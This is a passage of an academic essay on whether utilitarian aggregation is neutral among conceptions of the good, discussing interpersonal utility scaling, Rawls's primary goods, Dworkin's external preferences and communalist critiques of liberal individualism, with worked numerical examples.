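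The method relies on what Harsanyi called the similarity postulate: once we have allowed for differences in taste, upbringing and so on, we may reasonably assume that people's basic psychological reactions are much the same. He admitted that no observation could confirm this directly, because nobody has access to another person's feelings. But he argued that we rely on the same assumption when we believe that other people have feelings at all. He thought it illogical to accept that someone else enjoys a good dinner and then refuse to estimate how much.

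This is a good reply to anyone who rejects all comparisons, but it doesn't show that a scale can be built from preferences alone. Comparing whole lives, Broome would rather have a philosopher's life and characteristics than an economist's, and he expects many economists would choose the opposite. They compare the two lives differently because their values differ. *Fair Utilitarianism* also reports that critics have often disputed Harsanyi's assumption that everyone would make these comparisons in the same way.

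Harsanyi's own example supports Broome's case. To compare the utility he would get from a new car with the utility a friend would get from a new sailing boat, Harsanyi would ask how much utility he would get from the boat if he had the friend's hobby and skill. Broome replies that this is an estimate of how much the boat benefits the friend's life, so it already assumes an idea of benefit that doesn't come from preferences. He concludes that utilitarianism based purely on preferences fails because it can't compare one person's good with another's.

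The economist Ken Binmore suggests that social evolution could produce the missing agreement, because people copy the attitudes of those who do well in negotiations. He argues that everyone would eventually make the same comparisons. But in these comparisons, powerful people's preferences would count as more intense than other people's, so a utilitarian who used them would give the powerful the largest shares. Broome objects that this could only explain what people will believe, and gives nobody a reason to act on it.

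Hedonists might have an easier task if they could find a single quantity of pleasure in everyone's mind. Robert Sugden, in the collection by Fleurbaey and colleagues, says that nobody has come close to finding one and that, given what neuroscience has learned about the brain, it is not credible that one exists. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth measured pleasure in units of the smallest increase a person could notice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that, on this measure, a more sensitive person gains more from the same rise in income.

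Utility also may not measure amounts of well-being, even for one person. If one policy gives two people 5 units of well-being each and another gives one person 10 and the other nothing, both total 10 units. But if utility is the square root of well-being, total utility is about 4.5 under the equal policy and 3.2 under the unequal one. Adding up utilities would then give priority to people who are worse off, which isn't what utilitarians mean by adding up well-being. Sen raised an objection of this kind against Harsanyi.

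Greaves, in *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by denying that amounts of well-being have a precise meaning before we choose how to measure them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that she compares them to the sizes of boxes in a warehouse. We can see which of two boxes fits through a smaller door, but "twice as big" could refer to height, surface area or volume. If well-being is like this, utilitarians can choose the measure that risky choices provide. This would answer Sen, but it would also mean that we decide part of the utilitarian scale.

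### Scaling by range

One way to avoid guessing at other people's feelings is to give everyone a scale of the same length. Range scaling does this by setting each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) propose adding up everyone's utilities after scaling them this way. They show that only this rule satisfies a certain set of conditions, which are weaker versions of those the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed for combining people's preferences.

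Karni and Weymark reach the same rule by adding a condition of impartiality to Harsanyi's assumptions. They measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another by a difference in probabilities. Suppose a singer thinks a concert is as good as a 70% chance of her best option and a 30% chance of her worst, and a lecture is as good as a 40% chance of her best and a 60% chance of her worst. Her preference for the concert then has a strength of 0.3. If her neighbour prefers the lecture by 0.3 and nobody else minds either way, the two events are equally good for society under the impartiality condition. This condition implies that everyone's weight is the same.

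Karni and Weymark acknowledge that using the scale this way is a moral decision. It treats people as though they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. The two also discuss Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont's criticism that Harsanyi wasn't entitled to his symmetry assumption, because he considered only one set of preferences and never asked what would happen if people exchanged them. Karni and Weymark show that equal weights don't require such exchanges, as long as strengths of preference are comparable.

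Giving everyone the same range can have odd results. Suppose there is one dose of morphine left for Singer's earthquake victims, and it can go only to the person with the crushed leg or the person with the gashed thigh. Each victim's best option is to receive the dose and each one's worst is to go without, so range scaling gives both claims a value of 1 and ranks the two options equally, even though one victim is in agony and the other is in slight pain.

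The difference returns if the scale covers more possibilities, including how well or badly the victims' lives might go in other respects. Untreated agony would then take up much more of one person's scale than slight pain would of the other's. But someone has to decide which possibilities to include.

### Scaling by variance

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord favour a different scale in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They mainly ask how someone unsure which moral theory is true should weigh the theories against each other, but they think their arguments also bear on weighing people's preferences. They would give everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of how far the numbers spread around their average. To do this, they divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

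Suppose a village hall has ten possible uses on Saturdays. A worshipper values a prayer meeting at 1 and everything else at 0. A games player values each of five games at 1 and everything else at 0. Range scaling leaves these numbers as they are, so the prayer meeting and the five games tie with a score of 1 each.

The worshipper's average is 0.1. One use lies 0.9 above it and nine lie 0.1 below, so the variance is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01)/10, which is 0.09, and the standard deviation is 0.3. The player's average is 0.5, and every use is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5. When we divide by the standard deviations, the prayer meeting scores 1/0.3, or 3.33, and each game scores 1/0.5, or 2, so the prayer meeting wins.

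Sen and Andrew Sepielli both argued that range scaling is arbitrary by pointing to other possible scales. Sen mentioned a rule that gives everyone the same sum of utilities above their worst option. When the number of options is fixed, this is the same as equalising the distance from the worst option to the average. Sepielli asked why one shouldn't equalise the distance from the average to the best. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors also consider equalising the average distance from the median.

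| What the rule makes the same for everyone | Prayer meeting | Each game | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from worst to best | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Distance from average to best | 1.11 | 2 | A game |
| Distance from worst to average | 10 | 2 | Prayer meeting |
| Standard deviation | 3.33 | 2 | Prayer meeting |
| Average distance from the median | 10 | 2 | Prayer meeting |

All five rules are impartial between the two people, but some favour certain conceptions of the good. Three benefit someone who cares about only one thing, and one benefits someone who would be content with any of several things. A council could therefore favour one sort of conception by its choice of scale, without anyone saying that prayer is better than games.

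Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord judge the rules by whether they give each side an equal say. A third villager might dread one use of the hall and like the other nine equally. These preferences are the reverse of the worshipper's, so it seems that the two claims should have the same strength. Equalising standard deviations does this, since the standard deviation is 0.3 for both. But if we equalise the distance from average to best, avoiding the dreaded use scores 10 against the worshipper's 1.11, and if we equalise the distance from worst to average, the scores are reversed. This seems a good reason to reject the last two rules.

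They object to range scaling with the case of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives 1% to a theory that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden and forbids all lying. A murderer comes to the door looking for her family. Range scaling makes the gap between best and worst the same size for both theories, so a single lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Sophie must therefore tell the murderer the truth, even though she is almost certain that she should lie. Variance scaling reduces the influence of theories like the second, which put nearly everything into two widely separated groups.

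They also give two formal arguments for variance. One treats a person's utilities as a point in space, with one dimension for each option. People who don't care which option wins lie on the line where all their utilities are equal, and they have no influence on the result. The further someone's point is from that line, the more say they have. If we measure this as straight-line distance, it is proportional to the standard deviation. But if we count only the largest difference on any single option, the argument supports range scaling, and if we add up the differences on all the options, it supports scaling by the average distance from the median.

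The other argument borrows the idea of voting power. Suppose we slightly increase one view's weight without knowing which other views it will compete with. Under variance scaling, this extra weight is worth the same whichever view receives it, if we count both the chance of changing the result and how much better the new result is according to that view. If we count only the chance of changing the result, the argument leads to another scale, based on the average difference between any two options. The three philosophers think their own versions of both arguments are the most natural, but they recommend variance scaling only tentatively.

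They consider the objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory. If a theory implies that little is at stake in some decision, perhaps we should accept that and not inflate its claim. This objection is weaker when the claims belong to people. Someone with enormously strong preferences might get their way in everything, and the other villagers could reasonably find that unfair. Yet people sometimes have good reason for their strong preferences, as in the case of the crushed leg, and fairness may require us to give way to them.

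A collaborator on the project sounds less satisfied with its results. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* says that the search for a principled way to scale each set of utilities failed "in a certain sense". It also notes that no method of this general kind can ignore irrelevant alternatives or be immune to lying unless one party dictates the result.

Both problems arise in the village hall. If the committee crosses off the four uses that nobody wants, the worshipper values one of the remaining six and the player values five. Their standard deviations are then the same, about 0.37, and the prayer meeting ties with the games. Range scaling would still give a tie, but it has a similar weakness. If the committee adds a casino that the worshipper dreads as much as she loves the prayer meeting, and that the player values at 0, her scale runs from 0 for the casino to 1 for the prayer meeting, with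 everything else at 0.5. The prayer meeting then totals 1 and each game totals 1.5, so the worshipper loses because of an option that nobody would have chosen.

Scaling over every option people might face, not just those on today's list, would make the result depend less on what the committee happens to consider. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prefer this approach, partly because it allows a decision to matter more to one side than the other. They also show that scaling each decision separately can lead to choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. But they concede that the wider scale is much harder to use, since we rarely know where an option falls among all possible options.

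Under variance scaling, the player could also gain by falsely claiming to care only about chess. The false report has a standard deviation of 0.3, so chess scores 3.33, the same as the prayer meeting. The player would gain even though the committee had weighted both villagers equally.

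## Whether satisfying preferences is a neutral standard

Resident P could object to a council that counted pleasure, because comfort was the policy P wanted least. A council that counts satisfied preferences seems to escape this sort of objection, because it considers only what each resident wants, how strongly, and how far each policy would provide it. It doesn't have to decide whether prayer is better than chess. Harsanyi defended this standard in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* with his principle of preference autonomy.

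Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, sets out two requirements for a public standard of welfare where reasonable people disagree about the good. Each person should recognise in it the things she wants for herself, weighted roughly as she weights them, and it should not treat any conception of welfare as superior to another. Arneson thinks preferences meet both requirements better than anything else could. He compares the good, on this view, to an empty basket that each person fills according to her own considered judgments. He defines a preference as a sincere judgment about what is best for oneself, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but thinks she would be better off without it doesn't, in this sense, prefer to smoke.

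In *Taking Utilitarianism Seriously* (1996), Kelly presents utilitarianism as a serious rival to Barry's theory of justice. Cross explains that Kelly's utilitarian state stays neutral by maximising total utility without considering the content of people's preferences. Kelly thinks this gives people's conceptions of the good as much room as possible and interferes with them as little as possible.

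Such a state may be neutral in its reasons without being neutral in how it treats different pursuits. Suppose it can fund a footpath that 50 walkers want or a telescope that 10 astronomers want, but not both, and all 60 care equally. It builds the footpath. It doesn't base this decision on the merits of walking, so it seems to meet neutrality of justification. But the astronomers get nothing, and will get nothing next year if the numbers stay the same, so the state fails Patten's standard, neutrality of treatment.

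Even the state's reasons may not be neutral. Arneson concedes that "in a sense, subjectivism is obviously non-neutral", because it identifies the good with getting what one prefers. Kelly quotes this remark but thinks little follows from it, since Arneson isn't trying to define the word "good". Rawls had argued some years earlier that a great deal follows from treating satisfaction as the only good.

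### Rawls on bare persons

In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), Rawls distinguishes theories of justice that recognise many rational conceptions of the good from those that recognise only one. Plato and Aquinas recognised only one. Rawls thinks utilitarians also recognise only one, the satisfaction of desire, although they seem to recognise many because they let people want whatever they like. In his view, utilitarianism adapts the old idea of one true good to a democracy whose citizens want different things.

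His example is a form of utilitarianism that Arrow had described but not endorsed. It ranks people as better or worse off than one another without measuring by how much. Citizens make these comparisons with a function

w = u(x, y)

where w is a person's overall well-being. The x stands for circumstances, such as income, rights and opportunities, and the y for the person, including abilities, character, desires and final ends. The function can serve as a public standard only if all citizens rank every combination of x and y in the same way.

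The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm argued that people can always do this, even when their tastes differ. If two people's preferences differ, some fact about them must explain the difference, and we can include that fact in what they rank. An opera lover and a darts player disagree about how to spend an evening, but they might agree that opera is better for someone with an ear for music and darts for someone with a steady hand.

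Suppose people live in either a quiet valley or a busy port, and have either contemplative or competitive aims. Everyone accepts the following scores, of which only the order matters.

| Circumstances | Contemplative aims | Competitive aims |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet valley | 6 | 3 |
| Busy port | 2 | 8 |

Contemplative people do better in the valley and competitive people do better in the port, which is unobjectionable. But everyone also agrees that a competitor in the port is better off than a contemplative in the valley. A contemplative woman should therefore be glad to move to the port and exchange her aims for competitive ones, if she can. A competitor who can't leave the valley should take up contemplation, which would raise his score from 3 to 6.

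Rawls calls people who reason like this "bare persons". They will consider any new conviction, and abandon any attachment or loyalty, if that promises a higher score. He thinks they make psychological sense only if we assume, as Sidgwick did, that people's good is agreeable feeling. Arrow felt that reducing a person to a list of qualities denied that person's individuality.

Real citizens have commitments and judge other people's lives by them. Rawls imagines a society in which some people value the contemplation of nature, gentleness and the care of natural things, while the rest value self-discipline and enjoy the risk and excitement of competition. Each group regards the other's way of life with distaste, if not contempt. The contemplatives might well rank the competitor in the port last, while the competitors would rank him first, so the two groups share no function u. Rawls thinks they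 can still live together if they agree on principles of justice, and he would compare their shares of primary goods instead of their well-being.

Rawls moves rather quickly from the claim that people share a ranking of lives to the claim that they would be ready to change their aims. A woman could admit that atheists are better off than she is and remain a Catholic because she thinks Catholicism is true. But a utilitarian official doesn't share her reason for remaining Catholic. If the public scale ranks another set of aims higher, the official has grounds for encouraging her to adopt them, which isn't neutral. In a divided society, where people share no such ranking, the official would first have to invent one. So Rawls's argument seems to succeed against utilitarians who want to rank whole lives, including the aims people have.

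### What the argument leaves standing

Barry was not a utilitarian, but he thought Rawls had refuted only an extravagant version of the view. In a chapter of the collection by Fleurbaey and colleagues, he defends the more modest claim that it is better for people to get what they actually want than not to get it, provided nobody else gets less of what they want.

Barry's claim doesn't require anybody to be a bare person, because one can hope that the contemplatives get what they want without hoping that they come to want something easier to get. Similarly, the fan of a losing football team wants that team to win, and winning matters to him only because he is already loyal to it. Telling him to support a better team because he wants his team to win would misunderstand what he wants.

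The claim's drawback is that it leaves most political questions open. As it stands, it doesn't apply to any policy with losers. If we can measure satisfaction and compare it between people, we can extend the claim to a choice between, say, a car park and a playground, where some people gain and others lose but everyone's wants stay the same. Barry doesn't think we can extend it to choices that would change what people want. It doesn't help a council decide what schools should teach, because the children's wants will partly depend on the decision.

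Voorhoeve uses an example to show why these choices are difficult. Paul is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker. By his present values, the best outcome is to be a successful artist who still cares about art, and the worst is to be a struggling artist with a banker's desires. If we score these at 1 and 0, as in range scaling, his present life scores 0.8, and being a successful banker with a banker's desires scores 0.3. But business school would change Paul's values, and by his new values the successful banker's life would score 1.

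Suppose a public fund will pay for Paul to attend either art school or business school, and the official in charge wants to judge only how far Paul would achieve his aims after each. By the values Paul has now, art school scores 0.8 and business school 0.3. By the values he would have at the end of each course, business school scores 1 and art school 0.8. The official therefore has to choose between an artist's aims and a banker's. Voorhoeve objects that using Paul's present values ignores how he will later see his own life, while using his later values ignores his present concern about the sort of person he becomes. Voorhoeve suggests turning to a list of goods that people with many different conceptions of welfare would recognise.

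Even Barry's modest claim is not neutral. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the US Supreme Court allowed states to make homosexual sex a crime because a majority thought it immoral. Barry observes that if it is good for people to get what they want, such relations can't be bad in themselves when both partners want them. Supporters of these laws often believed that such relations were bad in themselves. Barry may well be right, but a state that relied on his claim would reject these supporters' conception of the good.

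### The ecologist and the dam

Barry had another objection to utilitarianism, which he made in *Justice as Impartiality* with the story of a referendum. The voters have to decide whether to build a dam that would wipe out the snail darter, a rare fish. An ecologist campaigns against the dam and loses. (The fish is real. In 1978 the US Supreme Court halted the Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect it, and *Preservation of Species* describes how Congress responded by amending the Endangered Species Act the same year.)

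If the ecologist accepts Barry's theory of justice, she can regret the decision without thinking it unfair. But suppose she is a utilitarian, and the vote accurately reflects which policy would maximise utility. She must then believe that the dam makes things better, because it produces the most utility, while also believing that it makes things worse, because a species will die out.

Kelly answers that she faces two separate questions. The first is how to organise a society whose members disagree, and as a utilitarian she thinks the state should maximise utility whatever they want. The second is what she herself should work for, which she decides by her ecological beliefs. When the two conflict, she gives priority to the social objective, just as a citizen who accepts Barry's theory has to give priority to justice.

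Cross doesn't think this removes the conflict. Someone who designs institutions to maximise utility need not care whether citizens pursue that goal. But the ecologist is a citizen, and she holds two opposed views about which outcome is best. To give utility priority, she would have to care more about maximising it than about her own convictions on every public question, and hardly anyone takes part in politics like that. Cross also denies that utilitarians can avoid the conflict by saying that maximum utility isn't a conception of the good. They represent rival conceptions abstractly, as numbers for weight and intensity, but they still think a higher total is a better outcome.

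A utilitarian might reply that one can consistently think the dam bad for the fish and good on balance. This is true for someone who thinks that species and human wants both matter, but it doesn't help someone who thinks that only preferences matter. Suppose 600 people want the dam and 400 want to save the fish, all equally strongly. The ecologist believes that the fish would be worth saving even if everyone else wanted the dam. A utilitarian would count her belief as one preference among the 400, or as 1 against 999 if she persuaded nobody.

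*Public Provision of Environmental Goods* distinguishes want-regarding from ideal-regarding reasons for protecting nature. A utilitarian state treats an ecologist's ideal as a want, and some writers think it is only a want. Douglas Williams (1994) quotes William Baxter, who held that everyone is entitled to their own preferred definition of Walden Pond, the lake that Thoreau made famous. On this view, the government should give environmental values no special protection.

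Preference utilitarians disagree about what has value. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) review a dialogue in which Österberg says that value lies in the satisfaction of people's preferences, and Rabinowicz says that it lies in the things they prefer. An ecologist would probably like Rabinowicz's version better, since it attaches value to the survival of the fish. But she would still have to accept that their survival is valuable because people prefer it.

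Kelly could treat maximum utility only as a rule for institutions. Freiman (2013), in *Utilitarianism and Public Justification*, follows Russell Hardin and Robert Goodin in using utilitarianism as a guide to public affairs while leaving open whether it is right about the rest of morality. The ecologist could then say that the dam makes things worse but that the state was right to build it. She would need a reason for this rule other than that satisfying preferences is good. The obvious reason is fairness, and Kelly thinks utilitarians such as Harsanyi and Singer can be read as working out what fairness and equal concern involve. This would resolve the contradiction but also turn utilitarianism into a theory of what people owe one another, like Barry's. The 400 could then ask why fairness means adding up preferences rather than, for instance, protecting what matters most to each side.

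### Which preferences to count

Few utilitarians would count every preference as they find it. A villager may want to drink from the nearest well because he doesn't know that it is contaminated with cholera, and a planner who counted this preference would help to kill him. Harsanyi therefore distinguishes manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from true preferences, and counts only the true ones. Someone's true preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for making a rational choice.

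This filter most affects ways of life that depend on disputed facts. Suppose a pilgrim wants to walk barefoot to a shrine because she believes its relics heal the sick. A planner who thinks they don't may conclude that her true preference is to stay at home, while one who thinks they do may conclude that her sceptical neighbours would truly prefer to join her. The planner could exempt religious beliefs from correction, but a man who arranges his life around astrology might then ask why his beliefs aren't exempt too. Harsanyi also says that strong emotion can distort a preference, but a convert might reply that she saw most clearly when her emotions were strongest.

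People can remain malicious even when they are better informed. If 1,000 spectators would each gain 1 unit of utility from watching a beating and the victim would lose 500, the beating would increase total utility. Harsanyi excludes sadistic, envious, resentful and malicious preferences from the calculation. He thinks utilitarian duties come from goodwill towards others, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite.

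Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences limits what his theorem about adding utilities can show. Suppose a man wants his dead rival's grave left unmarked, out of pure spite, and nobody else minds. The Pareto principle implies that leaving it unmarked is better. Harsanyi can't accept that, so he has to restrict the principle to preferences that aren't antisocial.

It can also be hard to tell which preferences are legitimate. When tenants want the baron to have less water, he may call their preference envy while they call it justice. A congregation may believe that sinners ought to suffer without seeing any malice in that belief. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward, but he didn't offer one.

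In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin worried about a broader class of preferences, which he called external. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, while an external preference is for other people to have them or go without. Suppose 40 people want a swimming pool to swim in, 50 want a theatre to go to, and 20 who would use neither want the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin thinks this is a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from their own preferences and again from their admirers'. In a worse case, many healthy people want scarce medicine to go to white patients before black patients who need it more. A planner who counts these preferences equally may treat black patients as though they mattered less.

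The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this isn't double counting, because each swimmer and each admirer has one preference, which the planner counts once. Hart seems right about the arithmetic. Dworkin later gave a better argument, using the example of Sarah, whose many admirers want her preferences to count twice. If a utilitarian gives weight to their wish, Sarah will count for more than one. This contradicts the principle of equal weight, which was the utilitarian's reason for counting the admirers' preferences.

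But if external preferences include every preference about the world beyond one's own life, the planner must exclude the ecologist's. She wants the snail darter to survive for its own sake, and may never expect to see one. If all 400 opponents of the dam are like her, and the 600 supporters want cheaper electricity for themselves, the planner counts 600 preferences for the dam and none against it. The planner would still count an opponent who enjoyed watching the fish. Arneson's version has a similar effect because, as Voorhoeve explains, it measures a person's welfare only by her preferences on her own behalf.

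The example of Sarah supports a narrower filter that removes only preferences about how much other people should count. It would remove the racist preference about medicine and keep the ecologist's preference about the fish. It would also keep the preferences of a majority that considers homosexual sex depraved, since people can think this without thinking that anyone's interests matter less. Dworkin wanted to exclude those preferences too. A planner might exclude them by ignoring preferences about how other people live while counting preferences about fish and landscapes. That would still discount the preference of a missionary who thinks nothing is more important than her neighbours' salvation.

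The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about how preferences arise. In the fable of the fox and the grapes, the fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster points out that a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. Similarly, if employers keep women out of a profession, women may stop wanting to enter it, and a planner who counts only preferences may find nothing wrong.

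As Barry reads him, Elster thinks preferences are irrational if they adapt without the person's knowledge, and that only deliberate changes are rational. Barry calls this absurd. People who grow up in Mexico come to like enchiladas and people who grow up in India come to like curry, and neither taste is irrational. A tone-deaf man who gives up on a musical career is being sensible. Barry thinks that when an adapted preference is irrational, the cause is something other than the adaptation, often a false belief like the fox's belief that the grapes are sour. Even then, he says, there is no point in forcing caviar on someone who doesn't want it.

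A filter based on Elster's distinction could give different weight to the preferences of people who want the same things. The preferences of a man who joined Cassian's monks as an adult and trained himself to obey would count in full. Those of a woman who grew up in a strict religious village and has never wished to leave might not, though she may be just as devoted. To discount her contentment, an official would have to estimate what she would have wanted if she had grown up elsewhere, and the answer depends on which other place the official considers.

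Without the filter, however, the planner still has no complaint against the employers. Barry would judge them by the opportunities they offer, not by how many women want the jobs, so he would consider discrimination unjust even if it had discouraged every woman from applying. His approach protects the women who might have wanted a career and leaves the villager's preferences alone, but it relies on a standard of fair opportunity that cannot be derived by counting preferences.

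## Whether counting individuals favours individualist ways of life

Rawls, like Barry, considers what a society offers people, not how far it satisfies their preferences. He compares people by their shares of primary goods, which he defines as things a rational person wants whatever else he wants. If these goods are useful in every way of life, a state can weigh each person's share equally and leave people to decide how to use it. His critics replied that these goods suit people who want to live independently better than people who want a communal life.

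### Goods for any plan of life

The primary goods that society distributes are rights, liberties and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect (the conditions that support people's sense of their own worth). Rawls thinks a person's good consists in carrying out the most rational long-term plan of life open to them. Plans differ, but people with more liberty and money can generally expect to carry out theirs more successfully. For example, a nun needs freedom of worship and sound housing, and a racing driver needs freedom of movement and a car.

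Because people disagree about which ways of life are better, Rawls uses primary goods as the public measure of how well off people are. He doesn't ask whether one person's plan of life is worth more than another's, as long as both are compatible with justice.

The parties in the original position also need primary goods, because they don't know their own conceptions of the good and would otherwise have nothing to aim at. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, points out that this relies on the strong assumption that nobody, on learning who they are, will discover an aim that conflicts with getting more primary goods and matters more to them. If some people do have such aims, the parties can't be sure they are choosing well for everyone.

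### The villager and the socialist

Nagel argued in 1973 that primary goods are less useful to people whose conception of the good depends on how members of a society are related to one another. The original position assumes that the best anyone can wish for is "the unimpeded pursuit of his own path", a phrase that Patten quotes. Suppose a villager's ideal is a community that owns its land in common and works it together. Money and liberty are of some use to her, but she most needs neighbours who live the same way, and their liberties include the freedom to sell up and leave. As Adrian Piper summarises the objection in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, the parties may commit themselves to arrangements and later learn that these go against their deepest convictions.

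Adina Schwartz made a related objection in the same year. She argued that because the parties prefer more wealth to less, they will choose principles for a society whose members share that preference, and one of the parties may then discover that she is a socialist who finds such a society unacceptable. *A Theory of Justice* contains a partial answer in its point that nobody has to accept a larger share than they want. This is enough for a hermit, who can give his money away. The socialist can do the same, but she will still live in the kind of society she objects to, where people compete for wealth.

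Rawls replied to both critics in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975). He argued that a just society gives different ways of life a fair chance to establish themselves, since its members may form whatever communities they like. He thought that if a conception of the good can't keep its followers among free and tolerant people, we should ask whether it was viable and whether its passing is regrettable. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, he later treated the charge of arbitrary bias towards individualism as a misunderstanding. He said a liberal theory can recognise goods that are more than means to private ends, including the good of a well-ordered political society.

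Rawls also changed his account of why primary goods matter. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, he describes them as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate with others over a whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such people can form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. Piper observes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that these revisions make the original position openly value-laden. Rawls thereby concedes something to Nagel, because the list of primary goods now rests on an ideal of the citizen rather than on the claim that every rational person wants the same things. The villager can accept that ideal and still want to farm in common, but she has less reason to accept it if she thinks people should never reconsider the life they inherited.

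(Rawls didn't think of people as self-sufficient. He held that without society we would not develop reason, morality or even language. But this concerns where our abilities come from, and Nagel's objection concerns what people want to do with them.)

Allen Buchanan tried to defend primary goods without relying on an ideal of the citizen. He argued that anybody's conception of the good may be mistaken, so it is rational to keep the means of changing to another. Freedom of speech helps people discover their mistakes, and wealth helps them act on whatever they come to believe. Kis replies with an ascetic who gives away everything he earns beyond bare subsistence because there is so much misery in the world. The ascetic admits that he might become a hedonist in old age. If he saves for that possibility, he fails to live by what he believes now, and he would be ashamed of the hedonist he was saving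 for. This seems a good answer to Buchanan, because a person can admit that he might be wrong without setting aside the means to live differently.

### Self-respect in two kinds of society

Kis thinks the bases of self-respect are the most vulnerable item on the list. He compares two societies that both protect basic rights. The individualist one relies on private property, markets and associations that people join or leave as they please. In the communalist one, several people have claims on the same land or cattle, relatives and neighbours owe one another help that no contract specifies, and people belong from birth to the groups that shape their lives.

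Rawls identifies two social sources of self-respect, the equal rights that citizens publicly recognise in one another and the associations they freely form with people who share their interests. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to prefer the individualist society. A communalist can answer that people ought to base their self-respect on belonging to a tradition, not on plans that their chosen associates happen to admire. This is a disagreement about value, so psychologists can't settle it by finding out which society makes people more confident.

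Kis argues that a follower of Rawls can't settle the question by looking at the people who do worst. Suppose the poorest communalists in the individualist society have the same income as the poorest individualists in the communalist one, and each group lacks the kind of social support it thinks self-respect requires. The group with the heavier burden would have the stronger complaint, but we can't say which group that is until we know which view of self-respect is correct, and the comparison was supposed to avoid that question.

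### What people choose one at a time

In "Liberal Individualism and Liberal Neutrality" (1989), Kymlicka distinguishes three versions of the charge that a neutral state favours individualistic ways of life, and argues that each misinterprets liberal theory. In a passage Kis quotes, Kymlicka admits that a way of life costs more when few people share it. He argues that this isn't bias, because the number who share it depends on what people freely judge to be worthwhile. For example, socialists who can't persuade others will find it hard to gather the resources for a socialist community.

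Kis doubts that people's choices reveal such judgments. He describes how a market could displace a system in which households with a surplus give to those with a shortage. Some households sell part of their surplus, each expecting the others to go on giving. When too many do this, the gifts stop, and people who run short have to borrow. Nobody intended to end the old system or preferred the market after comparing the two.

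For example, suppose that when one of 100 households sells its surplus, it gains 3 and each of the other 99 loses 0.05. Each household is better off by 3 if it sells, whatever the others do. But if they all sell, each gains 3 and loses 99 × 0.05, or 4.95, so each ends up 1.95 worse off than if none had sold.

An official who added up the households' interests with equal weights would find a total loss of 195 and would want to preserve the gifts. So the bias towards the market here comes from letting each household decide separately, not from counting households equally.

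Kymlicka could say that the households are free to sign a contract to go on sharing, and that a liberal state would enforce it. This would work for a generation, but Kis's communalists want a community that people belong to from birth, and the children would not have signed the contract. Kis adds that people who refuse to join a commune inside a market society have not rejected a communalist society, because such a commune may offer its members far fewer opportunities than they would have if everyone lived communally. He thinks communalists are wrong to consider their society superior, but he doesn't think Kymlicka can show this by pointing to what people choose.

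### Three claims about individuals

People who complain of individualism may be objecting to any of three claims:

- Only individuals have moral standing. One can wrong the members of a nation, but not the nation itself.
- All value is value for individuals. Nothing is good unless it is good for somebody.
- The best life is one that a person has chosen for herself.

Accepting one of these claims does not commit anyone to all of them, though they are easy to confuse. Bentham could say that all value lies in the pleasures of individuals and still think a contented life is no worse for being unchosen. One of Cassian's monks could believe that every soul has the same standing and that the best life is one of obedience. An art lover might think that only people can be wronged and that a great painting would have value even if nobody ever saw it again.

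Giving persons equal weight doesn't require the claim about self-chosen lives, as the monk shows. Nor does it require that all value be value for individuals. Suppose a council ranks its policies by

W = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ + cL

where the Us are the residents' utilities, L is how well the local language is doing, and c is how much the council thinks the language matters in itself. If two residents exchange utilities and the language does as well as before, W stays the same. The council is therefore impartial among its residents, although it also values something that isn't a resident.

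Harsanyi's assumptions would exclude the extra term because of the Pareto principle, not symmetry. Let c be 1, and suppose a new road makes one resident better off by 1, leaves everyone else as they were, and harms the language by 2. The council's formula ranks the road below doing nothing, but the Pareto principle, stated in terms of what is good for people, ranks it above. The principle therefore rules out counting goods that aren't good for anybody, and a utilitarian has to defend it separately from the equal weights.

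A scheme that counts only persons may need to assume that only individuals have moral standing. Seymour (2004), in *Collective rights in multination states*, thinks liberals should give up ethical individualism, because a state that contains several nations ought to write the collective rights of each into its constitution. Kymlicka thinks ethical individualism is compatible with recognising such nations. He defends minority rights on the ground that individuals need a culture to have meaningful options.

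Collective rights conflict with equal weight for persons when they give some persons' wishes extra weight. Suppose a federation contains a people of 90 and a people of 10. It gives each person's wishes a weight of 1, then gives each people an extra weight of 20 for whatever most of its members want. If each people is unanimous, the small one has a weight of 30, or 3 per member, and the large one has 110, or about 1.2 per member. The federation has counted the same wishes twice, and the second count gives more weight to each member of the small people. A right for each people to run its own schools would not have this effect if the federation weighed everyone's interest in schooling alike. Seymour may be right that peoples have claims of their own, and a liberal can accept this without counting any person for less.

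### A language and a congregation

A flood wall protects a whole town, but one could in principle add up its benefit household by household, since each has its own dry cellar. The benefit of a living language can't be added up this way, because no speaker has a portion of it that she could enjoy alone. The last speaker of a language, for example, has nobody to speak it with.

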